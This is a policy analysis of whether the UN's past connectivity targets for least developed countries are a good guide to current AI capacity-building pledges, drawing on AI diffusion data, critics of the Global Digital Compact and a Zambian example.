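By mid-2025, a summit on AI in Africa had resolved to set up a $60 billion fund, and the European Union had launched a €200 billion investment drive. The United Nations warned that several such announcements did not specify a source of funding. Even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere, including ten least developed countries, might still get nothing.

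The plan for the network had meanwhile become a request from Guterres that governments consider creating centres and offering them to a UN-supported network. This left host countries to start the centres and pay for them.

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two other bodies that the Advisory Body had recommended, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, with capacity gaps among the topics. The resolution did not set up a fund. That December, governments concluded the 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society with a text that supported AI capacity-building in developing countries but did not set up a fund either. Guterres was still calling for one in February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi. His target was $3 billion, the top of the range he had given the Assembly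 seven months earlier.

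## Whether the connectivity record is a good guide to AI

The AI pledges are too new to have results, so critics judge them by older promises. The pessimistic argument has four steps:

1. The connectivity targets made nobody responsible, relied on voluntary and private money, and tracked a weak indicator.
2. These features helped to cause the shortfall in the least developed countries.
3. The AI pledges share these features.
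4. So the AI pledges will probably fall short too.

The description of the targets is accurate for Target 9.c and roughly accurate for Target 8.F, which at least named the private sector and counted internet users. The claim about causes is much harder to establish.

### Did the design cause the shortfall?

Every LDC had the same target, with the same wording and no budget, so its design can't explain why only Bangladesh and Bhutan met it. The design may still have held all the LDCs back, but showing that would require similar countries with a better-designed target, and there are none.

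Poverty is the obvious rival explanation. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared countries' income per head with their access to electricity, internet use, digital skills and AI use, and found that all four rise closely with income. They describe a sequence in which people without electricity rarely have internet access, people without internet access rarely have digital skills, and people without those skills struggle to use AI. If that is right, most LDCs would have had low internet use in 2020 regardless of what the UN wrote in 2015. Conflict probably mattered as well. Afghanistan, Somalia and South Sudan were at war for much of the period, and an operator is unlikely to put up masts that it can't guard or refuel.

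Defenders of the market can add that private operators built most of the networks. 3G coverage in the LDCs rose by 23 percentage points in five years, although the target made nobody responsible for expanding it.

These replies are good, but poverty and design are compatible explanations. Governments knew in 2015 that the LDCs were poor, yet no one had agreed to pay for networks where customers couldn't. Poverty slowed the market, and nothing replaced it because that funding was missing.

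Better design might not have been enough, though. The universal service funds had a responsible body and a compulsory charge, and ITU still found them largely ineffective. Similarly, the longstanding UN target for foreign aid specifies who pays and how much (rich countries, 0.7% of national income), but only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded it in 2023, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025).

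The weak indicator probably did the least harm. ITU published estimates of internet use as well as coverage, and two years before the deadline Adam and Minges forecast that use would be very low, so governments that wanted to know how many people were online could find out. A better official indicator would have embarrassed governments more, but it probably would not have put many more people online.

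### The critics of the Compact

In 2024, while governments were still negotiating the Compact, critics writing in the online magazine Bot Populi objected that it treated private investment as "the holy grail" for digital infrastructure. They said its financing ideas, including those for AI capacity, ignored what had happened when governments left internet access to the market. They relied mainly on data from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. In 2023, only 5% of the world's people lived outside mobile broadband coverage, but 38% had coverage and did not use it. In Africa, the number of people with coverage who stayed offline grew between 2014 and 2020, even as networks expanded.

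The African figure is weak evidence of failure, because the usage gap can grow without anyone becoming worse off. When an operator puts up a mast in a district where nobody is online, everyone there moves from "not covered" to "covered but not using". Coverage of 95% is also a success for private building by any ordinary standard. The figures do show that networks alone leave many people offline, and buying computers for poor countries may likewise not be enough to bring users.

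The critics' single AI example raises a different problem. Meta had announced a translation model for 200 languages, 54 of them African. By the critics' account, the model was poor at Amharic, Tigrinya and two dialects of Twi, and two local organisations, Ghana NLP and Lesan, did better. Investors pulled out of local businesses anyway. If this is typical, private investment in AI can shrink a country's own capacity, which is worse than not reaching the country at all.

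They wanted public money instead, including a compulsory levy on big platforms, a measure Guterres had proposed for closing the connectivity gap. In 2025 he suggested only a voluntary contribution for AI.

Jesse and de Mooij (2025), in *Ushering in a New Era of Digital Governance*, a commentary from New York University, made a criticism closer to the argument's first step. Under the heading "Bold Targets, But No Playbook", they wrote that the Compact is vague about who will deliver its most ambitious goals, with what resources and by when. Their examples were connecting the remaining 2.6 billion people by 2030, connecting every school and hospital, and running national surveys of digital inclusion.

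None of those examples concerns AI capacity, and the Compact has no bold target for it either. Governments can't miss a target with no number or date, such as Target 8.F, which is a problem for the pessimistic argument. The more useful prediction is that people in the poorest countries will still have little AI capacity. The General Assembly is due to review the Compact in 2027, when governments could add figures.

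### What the targets were good for

Jesse and de Mooij also called measurable targets "a vital benchmark for accountability", and the connectivity record supports this. ITU publishes comparable figures for most countries every year, so anyone can see that Target 9.c failed, by how much and where. The target also gave ITU, the Broadband Commission and A4AI a common aim, even when they disagreed about what "affordable" meant. ITU was counting telephones long before 2000 and would have collected much of the data anyway, but without the target there would have been no benchmark to compare the data with.

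Whether global goals change what governments do is a separate question. Frank Biermann and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 studies of the political effects of the Sustainable Development Goals, published between 2016 and 2021. They looked for changes in three areas, as Scimex, in *UN Sustainable Development Goals are influencing narrative, not policy*, reported:

- political debate
- laws, regulations and policies
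- government departments, committees and programmes, whether new or reorganised

They found that the goals had changed how governments talk about development and helped them learn from each other, but that new laws and shifts in spending were rare.

The review covered all 17 goals, so it doesn't establish the effect of Target 9.c. Six years is also a short time to look for what the researchers called transformative change, and because the goals applied to every country, there was no comparison group. Still, if the same pattern holds for AI, the pledges will lead to strategies and conferences sooner than to computers and trained people.

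### How far AI use has spread

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) says that more than 1.2 billion people used AI tools within three years, a faster uptake than that of the internet, the personal computer or the smartphone. AI could spread this quickly because these people already had a phone or computer and an internet connection. AI companies only had to offer a product over networks that operators had spent decades building.

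The main reason to doubt the analogy is that the market may spread the benefits of AI without help. Dennis and colleagues raised the possibility that sharing these benefits internationally "may be redundant" for this reason. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded Llama 2, a language model that Meta gives away, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling.

In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its developer interface cost about $18 a month. That was 9% of average monthly income in India and 17% in Ethiopia, far above the Broadband Commission's 2% affordability threshold for an internet plan. Ordinary users can get a free chatbot, so the price mainly affects people who want to build something with the model.

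Some evidence suggests that AI reaches less educated people sooner than the internet did. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) compared AI use in 16 European countries in 2025 with internet use in the same countries when it was about as common. The typical gap between people with high and low education was roughly half as large for AI. Part of the difference may be because Europeans are now better educated, and the comparison covers whether people use AI, not how well they use it. A technology does not spread more evenly just because it arrives later, since internet banking also came later and showed no such improvement over the internet.

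The pattern across countries is less encouraging. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put AI use among people aged 15 to 64 at 27.5% in the global North and 15.4% in the global South. The gap had grown from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points since the first half of 2025, although people in the North were about 1.8 times as likely to use AI in both periods.

The table shows some of the countries for which Microsoft has separate estimates. The last column comes from Misra, Wang and colleagues.

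| Country | GDP per head | Working-age people using AI, early 2025 | Early 2026 | AI users as a share of people online, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $84,734 | 58.6% | 63.4% | 61% |
| United States | $82,769 | 26.3% | 31.3% | 28% |
| Brazil | $10,295 | 15.6% | 19.1% | 18% |
| Bangladesh | $2,551 | 6.5% | 7.8% | 14% |
| India | $2,481 | 14.2% | 17.6% | 20% |
| Zambia | $1,331 | 11.7% | 13.1% | 34% |
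| Rwanda | $1,010 | 6.0% | 7.2% | 17% |

Bangladesh met Target 9.c and Zambia missed it, yet a larger share of Zambians than Bangladeshis use AI. 3G reached nearly everyone in Rwanda years ago, but AI use there is about half of Zambia's. Meeting the connectivity target is evidently a weak predictor of how widely a country will use the next technology.

These estimates are much less reliable than ITU's. Microsoft starts from Windows computers and scales up for other devices and for phones. It also assumes a minimum level of computer access to keep the estimates for the poorest countries from being implausibly low, so those figures are partly assumption. Most LDCs don't generate enough data for a separate estimate and get a regional average instead. Eight East African countries, including Burundi and Uganda, all have the same 7.6%. Dividing the 2025 regional average by Uganda's internet use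 implies that 66% of Ugandans online use AI, a higher share than in Singapore, which is very hard to believe. An official survey-based indicator would be a real improvement, and it is the part of the connectivity effort most worth copying.

### What does not spread through a phone

A country's AI capacity depends on data centres and digital skills as well as chatbot use. High-income countries, with 17% of the world's people, host 77% of the capacity in shared commercial data centres, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Lower-middle-income countries host 5% and low-income countries less than 0.1%. Fewer than 5% of people in low-income countries have basic digital skills, compared with 66% in high-income countries.

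Computing power can be used from far away, whereas a mobile mast has to stand near its users. A programmer in Lusaka can rent a computer in Frankfurt, so judging access by the location of data centres overstates the shortage for anyone with money and a good connection. But renting leaves a country dependent on a foreign supplier, whose government may cut off access.

Data in local languages can't be rented, because for many languages hardly any exists. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compares AI use in countries whose main language has little text online with use elsewhere, adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age. It estimates that use in the first group was 2.1 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, a shortfall of about 20% of actual use. The range of uncertainty is wide, from 4% to 38%, and two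 of the paper's four methods could not rule out zero. The paper also groups countries roughly, placing Benin with the well-supplied languages and Côte d'Ivoire with the poorly supplied ones, though both have French as their official language.

Dennis and colleagues point out that these resources depend on each other. Data is of little use without computers to train models on it, and computers are of little use without people who can run them. Someone who buys a phone in a covered area can go online that day, but a country that receives only computers may get almost nothing from them. In this respect, the connectivity record makes AI capacity look easier to build than it is.

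AI also advances faster than mobile networks. A new mobile generation arrives about once a decade, and ITU still had to change from 2G to 3G partway through assessing Target 9.c. OpenAI released three versions of its coding model between November 2025 and February 2026. If officials defined minimum AI capacity as a particular computer or model, the definition would be out of date before the proposed fund had finished with its first group of countries. But fast progress also makes older AI abilities cheaper, at a rate rural masts have never come close to, so a minimum defined by what people can do with AI would become easier to reach each year.

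### A chatbot in Zambia

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), two researchers at Google DeepMind, argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. They define material benefits as goods or services that a person is "actually positioned to experience", rather than opportunities that depend on something else the person lacks. They accept that markets have spread consumer AI quickly, but doubt that markets alone can meet this standard.

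ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all available in Zambia by January 2025, so an indicator modelled on mobile coverage would put the country at 100%. But about 13% of working-age Zambians used AI in early 2026. Misra, Wang and colleagues conclude from the high share of AI users among Zambians who are online that the main obstacle in such countries is lack of access, and that demand already exists. Only about a third of the population was online in their data, so even if everyone online used AI, about two thirds of the country would still not use it directly.

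The demand may be weaker than it looks, because people already online tend to be richer and better educated than those offline. Many households stay offline because they lack the skills or see no need for the internet. A free chatbot offers them the kind of opportunity that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not count as a benefit.

Students who are online can benefit from AI. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that early users in low-income countries, like those elsewhere, used AI for learning, and suggested that how well AI performs in different languages may determine whether it narrows or widens the divide.

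Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also count benefits that reach people through someone else. If a nurse in a rural clinic uses AI to diagnose a patient correctly, the patient has benefited without owning a phone. A count of AI users would omit that patient but include a farmer who asked a chatbot about his maize in Bemba and got a wrong answer. For the two thirds of Zambians who are offline, equipping clinics, schools and farm advisers with AI would probably do more in the next few years than making another chatbot free.
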